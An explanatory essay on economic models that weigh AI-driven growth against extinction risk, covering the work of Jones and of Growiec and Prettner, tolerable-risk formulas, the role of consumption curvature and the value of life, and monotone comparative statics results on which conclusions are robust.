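# Which conclusions from economic models of AI growth and catastrophe are robust?

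## What do models of AI growth and catastrophe calculate?

Economists have built a few formal models that weigh the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which are higher consumption and, in some versions, longer lives, against the chance that it kills everyone. In these growth–risk models, an imagined planner chooses on behalf of the whole population. The approach grew out of research on how much people will pay to lower their own chance of dying, and government agencies already use figures from that research when they write safety rules. But growth–risk models also require estimates of how much growth AI would bring and how likely it is to end humanity, and nobody can measure either in advance. This raises the question of which results to believe.

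### The planner's choice

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) analysed the simplest form of the model, in which a planner chooses once whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption per person keeps growing at about 2% a year, as it has in the United States for a century and a half. AI raises growth to perhaps 10% a year but may kill every human at the moment it is adopted.

The planner compares the two paths by expected utility, which is the welfare in each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome, all added up. Jones gives death a welfare of zero, so the AI path is worth its welfare in the good case times the probability of survival. Suppose that the present path is worth 100 units and a successful AI path 125. At a 10% risk of extinction, adoption is worth 0.9 × 125 = 112.5 and the planner goes ahead. At 30% it is worth 87.5 and the planner declines.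 The two paths tie at 20%. This break-even point is the tolerable risk, p\*, the highest probability of extinction at which the planner still prefers to take the technology:

p\* = 1 − (welfare on the present path) / (welfare on the AI path if humanity survives)

All the difficulty lies in the two welfare figures. To get from consumption to welfare, economists commonly use the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula:

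u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person, with today's level set to 1. The exponent γ, the curvature, measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. (Economists also call it relative risk aversion, and some papers write it θ.) When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

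The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive rather than dead. Jones chooses it using the value of a life-year, v, which is what a year of life is worth in years of current consumption. A typical American figure for a year of life is $250,000, and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. With γ at 2, ū must be 7, so welfare today is 7 − 1 = 6.

That 7 is also a ceiling, which welfare approaches but never passes, however rich people become. Economists call this bounded utility, and it arises in the standard formula whenever γ is above 1. Infinite wealth would therefore raise welfare by only a sixth, from 6 to 7. A planner whose alternative was today's consumption for ever would accept a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%, to get it. In Jones's fuller model the figure is half that, 7%, because the present path also brings growth. When γ is 1, there is no ceiling. Each doubling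 of consumption adds the same 0.69 units of welfare, so enough doublings can justify almost any risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead set welfare to zero at a subsistence minimum and measure consumption in multiples of that minimum. When γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit of 1, and a person who consumes ten times the minimum already has a welfare of 0.9.

Two further inputs concern time. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less merely because it is later. At 1% a year, welfare 70 years from now counts for about half as much as welfare today; at 5%, it counts for about 3% as much. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving 40 years. The hazard rate also makes future welfare count for less, because humanity may not survive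 to experience it. In Growiec and Prettner's equations, a constant background hazard adds to the discount rate, and in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), extinction risk makes people more impatient in every scenario.

Models also differ in the source of the risk. A transition risk, like the one-time gamble above, comes from moving to a new technology. A state risk comes from remaining at a given level of technology and lasts as long as humanity stays there.

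### How uncertain the inputs are

Data support some of these inputs. Growiec and Prettner report that empirical estimates of γ tend to be above 1, and American regulators routinely value a life at $10 million or more. The other inputs are closer to guesswork. Growiec and Prettner try growth rates under AI from 5% to 40% a year and discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. Jones uses hazard rates of 1% and 2% a year, and calls both values "completely made up".

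Expert opinion does little to narrow the range. Growiec and Prettner list published guesses of "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends humanity. These run from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who both write on AI risk). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10–25%. Individual estimates also change. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives Hinton's more recent estimate as 10–20% and quotes his comment that anyone who offers such a number is making "a wild guess".

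Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same complaint about a statement by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk argues that the figure sounds scientific but no data support it. A 10% chance over ten years is equivalent to a hazard rate of a little over 1% a year, almost exactly the lower of the two values that Jones invented.

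Surveys give narrower but differing answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers, the median answer in 2023 was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similar outcome, and 10% on one wording of the question. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives medians for extinction by AI this century of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if rapidly.

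These estimates are for several different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute defines catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which falls well short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to forecasters having different time horizons, safeguards and endpoints in mind. Better definitions would remove some of the spread, but not the gap between 3% and 0.38%, because two groups gave those estimates for the same event over the same period.

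### Four kinds of conclusion

A growth–risk model can yield a point estimate, a sign result, a bound or an invariance, and these place very different demands on the inputs. The simplest of Jones's models can supply examples of three of them. In it the planner decides how many years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by a fraction g, say 10%, and carries a hazard δ, say 1%. One more year is worth having as long as

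δ × v ≤ g

that is, as long as the chance of losing everything, times what a year of life is worth, does not exceed the extra growth. With v at 6 the left side is 6%, and the planner starts the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more consumption, and once v reaches 10 the planner stops. With γ at 2 this happens when consumption is 57% higher, after about 4.5 years.

The cumulative risk of extinction over those years is 4%. This is a point estimate, a single number that is right only if every input is right. If the true hazard is 2% a year, for example, the left side of the rule is 12% from the outset, and the planner never starts.

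A sign result states the direction in which an answer moves when one input changes; economists call the exercise comparative statics. As γ goes from 1 to 2 to 3 in this model, the risk that the planner accepts falls from 33% to 4% to 2%. A reader who trusts none of these three numbers may still accept the direction. (With the hazard at 2% there is nothing left to fall, since the accepted risk is zero at every γ.)

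An invariance is a finding that some input makes no difference. The full version of the rule multiplies both sides by N/ρ, where N is the size of the population and ρ is the discount rate. Both sides have this factor because growth and catastrophe each affect everyone forever. It therefore cancels, so within this model the planner's choice doesn't depend on the number of people or on how heavily the planner discounts the future. The planner makes the same choice for a thousand people as for eight billion, and at a discount rate of 1% as at 5%.

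A bound, or threshold, is a limit that holds however much some input changes. In Jones's one-time gamble, for example, with γ at 3, the planner refuses any extinction risk above 2.6% even if AI delivers infinite consumption at once. The reader doesn't need a forecast of growth under AI to use this limit, since no forecast could raise it. But the 2.6% still depends on a v of 6, 2% growth without AI, the discount rate, and the assumption that AI does nothing to lengthen lives.

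### Robust to numbers and robust to structure

A robust conclusion is one that holds across a stated range of inputs or assumptions. The most common test changes a model's inputs but keeps its equations the same. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI will arrive and that people can spend money to make it safer. Jones ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, which included an extinction risk between 0% and 2%, a preventable share of that risk between 0% and 100%, and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. In 65% of the runs, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33% it was to spend nothing.

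This is a fair test of robustness to parameter values. But all 10 million runs used the same equations, and more runs would not show what different equations would give.

A model's assumptions can remove or reverse the effect of the discount rate, and a survey of how people discount the future would not reveal this. The discount rate cancels out in Jones's simplest model because all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. In the fuller model, growth takes time, so the discount rate matters. If AI also cures diseases, the discount rate's effect can reverse. Growiec and Prettner also find that the effect reverses when they replace certain extinction at a later date with a chance of extinction at the start.

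Some conclusions hold across models with different structures. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts several strands of growth theory into a common framework and compares what happens when machines can do all the work. Under almost any standard assumptions, growth accelerates sharply and the share of income that goes to workers falls, though wages themselves may rise or fall. How far growth accelerates depends on how easily machines replace people and on limits such as natural resources.

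### The thesis and the main objection

Jones writes in the introduction to *The A.I. Dilemma* that "the goal of the paper is not to provide an exact answer", because the answer depends on parameters that economists cannot precisely quantify. The models instead show how the answer changes with the way one sets up the problem. If the same is true of the whole field, the main result of a growth–risk model is the direction in which its answer moves when an input changes, and the answer itself is little more than an illustration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers some support from outside economics by arguing that researchers who cannot estimate a probability precisely can still find out which assumptions matter.

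The main objection is that policymakers need magnitudes. A legislature that funds safety research has to choose an amount, and a regulator deciding whether to license a system has to judge whether the danger is above or below some threshold. Knowing that the threshold falls as γ rises doesn't help if nobody knows where the threshold is. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) gives a very simple calculation of the kind that people use in practice. If mathematicians can cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. Knowing only that research lowers the risk doesn't distinguish this from a cut of one in a trillion, which would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation.

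Jones's own work gives this objection some support. The 2025 paper has "how much" in its title, and its baseline answer is spending of 15.8% of GDP a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones declined to name the right number but said it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even this loose claim is about magnitude, so a result that gives only the sign could not have supported it.

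Someone who accepts the 2.6% limit on tolerable risk, with all its assumptions, and puts the actual risk at 10% can reject the gamble without estimating growth. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% needs the point estimates of tolerable risk, which differ widely. With γ at 2, the tolerable one-time risk is 4.9% in Jones's model when AI brings 10% growth, but about 0.001% in Growiec and Prettner's model, even though AI brings 30% growth there. Yet in both models the tolerable risk falls steeply as γ rises from 1 to 2.

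## Why can a direction hold when the number does not?

Most of the gap between Jones's 4.9% and Growiec and Prettner's 0.001% comes from the value each model assigns to a year of life. Jones sets that value from American data and keeps it the same at every γ. In Growiec and Prettner's model, γ and the unit used to measure consumption determine the value, which grows more than 4,000-fold when γ goes from 1 to 2. Correcting for this greatly raises the tolerable risk at γ = 2, but it is still lower than at γ = 1. Monotone comparative statics, a branch of economic theory, explains how and when a direction can survive such changes.

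### Growiec and Prettner's table

The March 2025 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* has a table of tolerable risks for a one-time gamble. Without AI, consumption grows at 1.75% a year forever. With AI, either everyone dies immediately or growth rises to 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% a year. Growiec and Prettner combine these five growth rates with discount rates of 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5%, and calculate the tolerable risk for each of the 20 pairs with γ at 1 and at 2.

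The tolerable risk of extinction ranges from 5.5% to 91% when γ is 1, and from 0.00014% to 0.0013% when γ is 2. It is lower under γ = 2 in all 20 pairs, by a factor of at least 11,000 and at most about 440,000. A planner facing a 1% risk of extinction would therefore accept it in every case where γ is 1 and refuse it in every case where γ is 2. Faster growth under AI raises the tolerable risk throughout the table, but a higher discount rate lowers it when γ is 1 and mostly raises it when γ is 2.

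Growiec and Prettner think the empirical literature allows any γ in this range, and they have changed their own baseline. In March 2025 they used γ = 2, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, which gives the tolerable risk of about 0.001%. In their April 2026 revision, they lowered γ to 1.5 and kept the other two inputs the same. This raised the tolerable risk to 0.28%, about 240 times the earlier figure, with no new evidence about how fast AI will make economies grow or how dangerous it is.

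### The hidden value of life

Growiec and Prettner's welfare formula is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ), or log C when γ = 1

where C is again consumption as a multiple of the subsistence minimum. The March 2025 version does not state the value of C today, but the results reveal it. With γ at 1, the formula for tolerable risk reduces to

p\* = ((g_AI − g) / ρ) / (log C₀ + g_AI / ρ)

where g and g_AI are the growth rates without and with AI, and C₀ is consumption today. With g_AI and ρ both at 5%, this is 0.65 / (log C₀ + 1). For that to equal 5.5%, log C₀ must be about 10.8. The entries for γ = 2 narrow this down to a C₀ of about 47,000.

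Today's consumption is thus 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. An American consumes close to $47,000 a year, so Growiec and Prettner most likely entered consumption in dollars, which puts the minimum at one dollar a year, too little for anyone to live on. The revised paper, which Growiec lists as published in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, describes the minimum as the level below which a person dies, but its 0.28% again requires a starting value of about 47,000. The replication files that Growiec and Prettner posted in May 2026 should show where the number came from.

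The choice matters because it fixes the value of a life-year, v, which is welfare today divided by the welfare that a 100% rise in consumption would add if its benefit did not shrink along the way. For this formula it works out as

v = (C₀^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ−1), or log C₀ when γ = 1

With C₀ at 47,000, a year of life is worth 10.8 years of consumption when γ is 1, about 430 when γ is 1.5, and 47,000 when γ is 2. At Jones's $40,000 of consumption per person, these are worth about $430,000, $17 million and $1.9 billion, compared with the typical American figure of $250,000. When γ is 2, a person in this model would pay about $1,900 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing a year of life, rather than the 25 cents implied by the American figure.

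If the subsistence level were a more realistic $1,000 a year, today's consumption would be 47 times that level. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, this change alone would raise the tolerable risk from 45% to 68% with γ at 1. With γ at 2, it would raise the tolerable risk a thousandfold, from 0.0012% to 1.2%.

The value of life could reasonably be set higher here than the American figure, which comes from how people treat risks to themselves. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity should tolerate extinction risk less readily than individuals tolerate their own risk of death, because when an individual dies, their family can carry on. But this argument applies equally at every γ, so it doesn't justify a value of life thousands of times higher when γ is 2 than when γ is 1.

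### The table with a fixed value of life

One can isolate the effect of curvature by holding v at 10.8, its value in the γ = 1 half of the table, and recalculating the γ = 2 half. This requires Jones's version of the formula, which includes the free constant ū.

The tolerable risk is the benefit of AI if all goes well divided by everything humanity would lose if it did not, with both measured in years of current consumption. Suppose growth with AI is 5% and the discount rate is 5%. With γ at 1, the benefit is 0.65 and the loss is 11.8, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 5.5%. With γ at 2, welfare has a ceiling, and AI helps only by bringing people closer to it. The average shortfall from the ceiling, weighted by the discount rate, is ρ/(ρ + g) = 0.74 without AI and ρ/(ρ + g_AI) = 0.50 with it, so the benefit is 0.24.

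The next step is to divide that benefit by the loss. In the published table, the loss at γ = 2 is 47,000, so the result is 0.24 / 47,000, or 0.0005%. With v held at 10.8, the loss is only 11.3, and the result is 0.24 / 11.3, or 2.1%. Curvature mainly affects the benefit, which it cuts from 0.65 to 0.24, while the huge fall in the published figures comes from the much larger loss.

| Growth with AI | Discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 2, published | γ = 2, v held at 10.8 |
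|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 45% | 0.00014% | 0.55% |
| 5% | 1% | 21% | 0.00042% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 3% | 8.7% | 0.00055% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 5.5% | 0.00051% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 91% | 0.00021% | 0.83% |
| 40% | 1% | 75% | 0.00072% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 3% | 53% | 0.0012% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 5% | 41% | 0.0013% | 5.4% |

With v fixed, the tolerable risk is still lower under γ = 2 in all 20 pairs, but by a much smaller factor, ranging from 2.6 to about 110. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the published figures fall from 45% to 0.28% to 0.0012% as γ rises from 1 to 1.5 to 2. With a fixed value of life, they fall from 45% to 9.8% to 4.6%. If v is 6, as in Jones's model, the last figure becomes 7.8%. This is slightly above Jones's own 4.9%, as expected with faster growth, so the 0.001% is no longer a puzzle.

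A higher γ also makes the planner more cautious when the danger takes another form. Suppose that AI is certain to kill everyone eventually. In Growiec and Prettner's results, the planner then requires at least 196 years of survival when γ is 1.5 and 379 years when γ is 2; the same formula gives 42 years when γ is 1. With v fixed at 10.8, the requirement is 42, 78 and 103 years for γ of 1, 1.5 and 2. The April 2026 revision adds a state risk, a yearly hazard that rises with consumption up to a ceiling. The highest ceiling that the planner accepts, again at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, is 1.7% a year when γ is 1, 0.009% when γ is 1.5 and 0.00004% when γ is 2. These ceilings use the inflated values of life, so their sizes are no more reliable than those in the first table.

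The direction depends on v staying the same or rising as γ rises. If γ = 2 came with a v below about 3.9, the planner in the pair with 5% growth and a 5% discount rate would accept more risk than at γ = 1 with a v of 10.8. In Growiec and Prettner's unit, v rises with γ, so the higher γ and the higher v both lower tolerable risk in their table. A different unit convention could have made v fall enough for tolerable risk to rise with γ in some pairs.

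### Why a sign needs less information than a size

Jones's simplest planner, who decides how many years to run a risky AI, shows why a direction can be easier to establish than a number. Let T be the number of years, δ the hazard rate and c(T) consumption after T years. The planner wants the largest value of

e^(−δT) × u(c(T))

which is the probability of surviving the T years times welfare afterwards. Taking logarithms does not change which T is best, so the planner can equally maximise

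log u(c(T)) − δT

At the best T, the slope of this expression is zero, which is another way of writing the stopping rule, δ × v = g. The textbook method asks how T must adjust to keep the slope at zero when an input changes:

change in T = (effect of the input on the slope) / (rate at which the slope falls as T rises)

At a smooth peak the denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator. A higher δ always lowers the slope, and by the same amount whatever people's welfare function is. The optimal run is therefore shorter for a more dangerous AI. We can conclude this without knowing γ, v or the growth rate.

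The size of the change depends on the denominator, which contains all of them. With growth at 10% a year and v starting at 6, halving the hazard from 1% to 0.5% lengthens the run from 40 years to 140 when γ is 1, and from 4.5 years to 11 when γ is 2.

### The single-crossing condition

The textbook method uses derivatives, so it works only for small changes in smooth functions. Monotone comparative statics avoids these restrictions by comparing options two at a time. In *Comparing Equilibria* (1994), Milgrom and Roberts write that it needs fewer assumptions than methods based on derivatives and can handle large, sudden changes.

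Compare a shorter run, T, with a longer one, T′. The advantage of the longer run is

log u(c(T′)) − log u(c(T)) − δ(T′ − T)

This rises as δ falls. So if the planner prefers the longer run at a hazard of 1%, the planner also prefers it at 0.5%. As the AI becomes safer, the preference can switch only from the shorter run to the longer one.

Economists call this the single-crossing condition. Write f(x, t) for the value of option x when some input has the value t. The condition is that if a higher option is at least as good as a lower one at some t, it remains at least as good at every larger t, and if it is strictly better it remains strictly better. On a graph of the higher option's advantage against t, the line may cross zero from below but never from above. (In the example, t is safety, so it goes up when the hazard goes down.)

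The proof that this settles the direction is short. Suppose x′ is the best option at some t, and let x be any lower option. Since x′ is at least as good as x at that t, single crossing implies that it remains so when t rises. Raising t therefore never gives the planner a reason to move down, though it may give a reason to move up. The argument doesn't use derivatives, and it holds even if the value of the options jumps or has several peaks.

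*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) proves that a condition of this kind is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose the choice is a single number and single crossing fails for some pair of options. A planner choosing between only those two will move the wrong way, or at least will have no reason not to. So no weaker assumption can guarantee the direction for every set of options.

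Choices with several parts need a second condition, quasisupermodularity. For example, a government might choose both how fast to develop AI and how much to spend on making it safe. Roughly, the condition requires that if doing more of one is worthwhile, it remains worthwhile when the government does more of the other. If the condition fails, an input that directly favours faster development might indirectly discourage it by changing safety spending.

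The theorem guarantees only that the choice does not move in the wrong direction, so it may not move at all. In Jones's model with v at 6, the planner never starts the AI when the hazard is 2%, and raising the hazard to 3% does not change that choice.

It also helps less with the one-time gamble in Growiec and Prettner's table, where the planner can only adopt or decline. With two options, saying that single crossing holds for γ at every level of risk is the same as saying that the tolerable risk falls as γ rises. We still have to show that it falls, and for curvature that takes a separate argument about the shape of the welfare function.

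### Which simplifications are harmless

Growth–risk models make many assumptions that nobody believes literally, such as growth at exactly 10% a year for ever. Milgrom (1994), in *Comparing Optima*, asked when such assumptions affect a model's conclusions. He found that when the best choice trades a benefit against a cost, many conclusions about direction that hold under a simple description of the benefit hold under any description of it. For instance, if a conclusion about a cautious investor holds whenever expected returns are a straight-line function of the investment, it also holds when they follow any curve.

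A shift that holds for every straight line of expected returns also holds for every curve. To rank two investments, the investor needs to know the expected return at only those two points. A straight line can pass through any two points, so some line ranks that pair the same way as the curve does. This argument requires the shift to hold for lines of every slope and height, because a result for one particular line would not extend to all curves.

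In Jones's model, the direction doesn't depend on the growth path of consumption. The advantage of the longer run depends on c(T) and c(T′), but it falls when the hazard rises, whatever their values. Growth could be 10% a year or 40%, slow down, or stop after a decade, and the planner would still never run a more dangerous AI for longer than a safer one. The direction does depend on the assumption that people's welfare stays positive, because the logarithm requires it. The model also assumes that the hazard can change without changing growth. If the more dangerous AI also brought faster growth, the planner might want to run it for longer.

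### When the inputs are themselves uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the planner knows the hazard and the growth rate, but a real planner would have only beliefs about them. In *Monotone Comparative Statics under Uncertainty*, Athey (2002) identified the conditions that the welfare function and the probabilities must each meet for a direction to hold on average over the possible outcomes.

The easy case is when the higher option's advantage increases as outcomes improve. Any shift of probability from worse outcomes to better ones then favours that option. *Micro Lecture Notes* (2021), a graduate text, calls the first condition increasing differences and the shift in probability first-order stochastic dominance. In Growiec and Prettner's gamble, the faster AI makes the economy grow, the greater the advantage of adoption over the present path. A planner who does not know whether AI will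 bring 10% growth or 30% can still conclude that putting more probability on 30% raises the tolerable risk, provided that the danger stays the same.

Some shifts of probability towards higher returns can lead a cautious investor to buy fewer shares. Buying more shares makes money when their return beats that of a safe asset and loses money when it does not, so the advantage changes sign only once. But the advantage need not keep rising with the return, because an extra dollar means less to an investor whom high returns have already made rich. If the shift also satisfies the monotone likelihood ratio property, the investor will not buy fewer shares. This property requires that, for every pair of outcomes, the shift makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (1998), Athey links it to log-supermodularity, which means that raising one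 variable increases the proportional effect of raising another.

The condition that the danger stays the same can easily fail. Suppose that in Growiec and Prettner's model, with γ at 1 and a 3% discount rate, AI will bring growth of either 5% or 40%. Without extinction risk, adoption is worth 12.4 years of current consumption in the slow case and 24.1 in the fast case, against 11.3 without AI. If the slow case is safe but the fast case carries a 60% risk of extinction, the fast case is worth only 9.6, so expecting faster growth makes adoption less attractive. The direction reverses once the risk in the fast case exceeds 48%, or 2.6% with γ at 2 and v at 10.8. The effect of expecting faster growth thus depends on how danger changes with growth, and the people who expect the fastest growth often also expect the most danger.

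Estimates of extinction risk differ so much that a planner may not want to settle on a single probability distribution. Dziewulski and Quah (2019) extended the theory to people who work with several candidate distributions, and found conditions under which greater optimism leads to a higher choice. In the one-time gamble, a planner who judges adoption by its worst case and considers risks from 0.38% to 10% acts as if the risk were 10%. Lowering the 10% estimate can therefore turn a refusal into an acceptance, while lowering the 0.38% estimate has no effect on the decision.

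### Comparing two planners

Shannon and Milgrom's theorem covers every value of an input, but many practical questions involve only two. A regulator may want to know whether an AI company would choose more risk than a planner who cares about everyone, or how one planner's choices would differ between γ = 1 and γ = 2. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that much weaker conditions are enough for these comparisons. One of its examples compares a monopolist with a social planner.

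Amir and Rietzke compare two real problems by placing an invented one between them. If the best choice does not fall in moving from the first problem to the invented one, and does not fall in moving from there to the second, then it does not fall between the two real problems. Only the invented problem must satisfy quasisupermodularity, though single crossing remains central to the comparison. When the functions are smooth, elementary calculus is enough to check the conditions.

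This could help with richer growth–risk models, in which a planner chooses the speed of development and the amount of safety spending together. If safety work slows development, or if slower development makes some safety work unnecessary, the two choices may work against each other, and the original theorem may not apply. A comparison between a company and a planner might still hold, but it would not extend to a third decision-maker whose aims lay outside the comparison.

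### Where the theorems stop

Knowing the direction of the planner's choice is not always enough to know the direction of its effects. In Jones's model, a higher hazard never lengthens the run, but the total risk the planner accepts depends on both the hazard and the length. With γ at 2, that total is 2.6% when the hazard is 0.1% a year, 5.3% at 0.5%, 4.4% at 1%, and zero at 2%. Safer AI can therefore lead the planner to accept more or less total risk, depending on the starting hazard, so we need the numbers to know how it affects humanity's chance of survival.

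The theorems also assume that an input can change on its own. This is hard to arrange for γ, which in the standard formula sets both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to accept uneven consumption over time. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their model cannot separate the two, and suggest a more general class of preferences that could. Until someone does this, a fall in tolerable risk as γ rises shows the combined effect of both traits, not just dislike of risk.

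A direction that holds in each of several models can fail for someone who averages over them. Quah and Strulovici (2012) note that the sum of two functions that each satisfy single crossing may not satisfy it, and they identify the extra condition that ensures it does. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely and some input can be low or high. In the first scenario, adoption is worth +2 at either value. In the second, it is worth −1 when the input is low and −3 when it is high. In neither scenario does raising the input change the best choice from adoption to refusal. But the average value of adoption falls from +0.5 to −0.5, so a planner who is unsure which scenario is true does switch.

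Finally, all these models have a single planner, but several companies and governments are developing AI, and each may speed up because the others do. Game theorists call this strategic complementarity, and *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) surveys the theory that extends monotone comparative statics to it. Such a race can have several equilibria, where no participant wants to change course alone. If a new policy makes every company a little more cautious, the fastest and slowest equilibria both become slower or stay the same. An equilibrium in between can become faster, and the companies may jump from one equilibrium to another.

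## Does tolerable risk always fall when extra wealth adds less to welfare?

In a one-time gamble on AI, a higher γ always lowers the tolerable risk, provided that the value of a life-year, v, stays the same and nobody would become poorer without AI. The proof works for any amount of growth. But the result matters less if AI also lengthens lives, because longer lives can justify a large risk at any γ. For people who live on much less than the average American, a higher γ can raise the tolerable risk.

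### How long to run a risky AI

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, Jones's simplest planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. The length of the run therefore depends on how fast v climbs as people get richer. In the standard welfare formula, a 1% rise in consumption raises v by

0.01 × (1 + (γ − 1) × v)

With v at 6, this is 0.01 when γ is 1, 0.07 when γ is 2 and 0.13 when γ is 3. The more quickly extra dollars lose their value, the more of them people will give up for another year of life. A higher γ makes v climb faster from the same starting point, so v reaches 10 sooner and the planner stops earlier. Jones reports these results:

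| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for an increase three times as large as the roughly 18-fold growth in American GDP per person since 1870.

Jones leaves out values of γ below 1, where the model gives strange results. When γ is below about 0.83, v falls as people get richer, so a planner who has started the AI never has a reason to stop it. At γ = 0.7, the lowest value Growiec and Prettner try, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the AI keeps running, but humanity would be so rich if it survived that expected welfare keeps rising.

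The model also assumes that consumption stops growing once the planner switches the AI off. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by letting consumption grow at 2% a year without AI and spreading the danger over the years in which the AI runs. With γ just above 1, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which cuts the accepted risk from 31% to 14%. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner never starts the AI. The numbers in the table depend heavily on a detail that Jones left out for simplicity, but a higher γ still never makes the planner run the AI for longer.

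### A proof for the one-time gamble

Now suppose the planner can only adopt AI or decline it. Without AI, consumption stays at today's level forever. With AI, one of two things happens immediately: either everyone dies, or consumption becomes x times today's level and stays there.

Set today's consumption to 1 and measure welfare in years of current consumption. A year of life today is then worth v. As people get richer, each small addition to consumption is worth s^(−γ) times what it would be worth today, where s is the level they have reached. Adding up these gains from 1 to x gives

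G = ∫₁ˣ s^(−γ) ds

which is log x when γ is 1, and (1 − x^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1) otherwise. A year on the present path is worth v and a year on the successful AI path is worth v + G, so the tolerable risk is

p\* = 1 − v / (v + G) = G / (v + G)

With v held at 6 and a tenfold rise in consumption, raising γ from 1 to 2 to 3 lowers G from 2.30 to 0.90 to 0.495, and the tolerable risk falls from 27.7% to 13.0% to 7.6%.

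The tolerable risk p\* always falls as γ rises. At any level of consumption s above today's, the value of an extra dollar, s^(−γ), is lower when γ is higher. G is a sum of such values, so it falls too. Since p\* can also be written as 1 / (1 + v/G), it falls whenever G does. This holds for every positive v and every x above 1, so we don't need to know how much growth AI will bring or what a year of life is worth.

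The proof also works for other welfare formulas. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster for one planner than for another at every level of consumption above today's, the first planner will tolerate less risk. Tolerable risk also falls as γ rises if consumption grows at a steady rate both with and without AI. A higher γ then shrinks the gains from growth in both cases, but it shrinks the gains at high levels of consumption most, and people reach those levels much sooner with AI. In Jones's fuller model, where AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the tolerable risk is 35% when γ is 1.01, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3.

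In the philosopher Ord's version of the trade-off, if AI makes life k times as good forever, the planner accepts a chance of survival as low as 1/k, whatever the discount rate. For γ of 1, 2 and 3, tenfold consumption makes life 1.38, 1.15 and 1.08 times as good, respectively. Ord finds it quite believable that some technologies could make life ten times as good, and is a little disconcerted that the planner would then accept a 90% chance of extinction.

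Ord adds that the most someone would pay for something is not always a good price. A person dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a nearby shop sells it for one dollar. Similarly, the tolerable risk p\* is the most the planner would accept if the only alternative were never to have AI. A planner who could develop AI more slowly and safely might do better to wait, even if the present risk is below p\*.

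### The ceiling on tolerable risk

When γ is above 1, G can never exceed 1/(γ − 1), however large x becomes. The tolerable risk therefore has a ceiling:

p\* < 1 / (1 + v(γ − 1))

With v at 6, the ceiling on tolerable risk is 25% when γ is 1.5, 14.3% when it is 2 and 7.7% when it is 3. A tenfold rise in consumption already makes a risk of 13.0% tolerable when γ is 2 and 7.6% when it is 3, so at these values it makes little difference whether AI multiplies consumption by ten or by a million. When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

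The ceiling is a stronger claim than the direction and has weaker evidence behind it, because it depends on how much people far richer than almost anyone in the data value an extra dollar. An economist writing for Equitable Growth (2025) notes that researchers know little about this outside a range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year, which covers about 85% of American households. If average consumption started at $40,000 and grew 10% a year, it would pass $140,000 after about 13 years. Jones's 55-fold rise would take it to $2.2 million.

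If γ is 2 up to $140,000 but only 1 above it, tolerable risk has no ceiling and keeps rising as consumption grows. A 55-fold rise in consumption would justify a risk of 20%, rather than the 14% it justifies if γ is 2 throughout.

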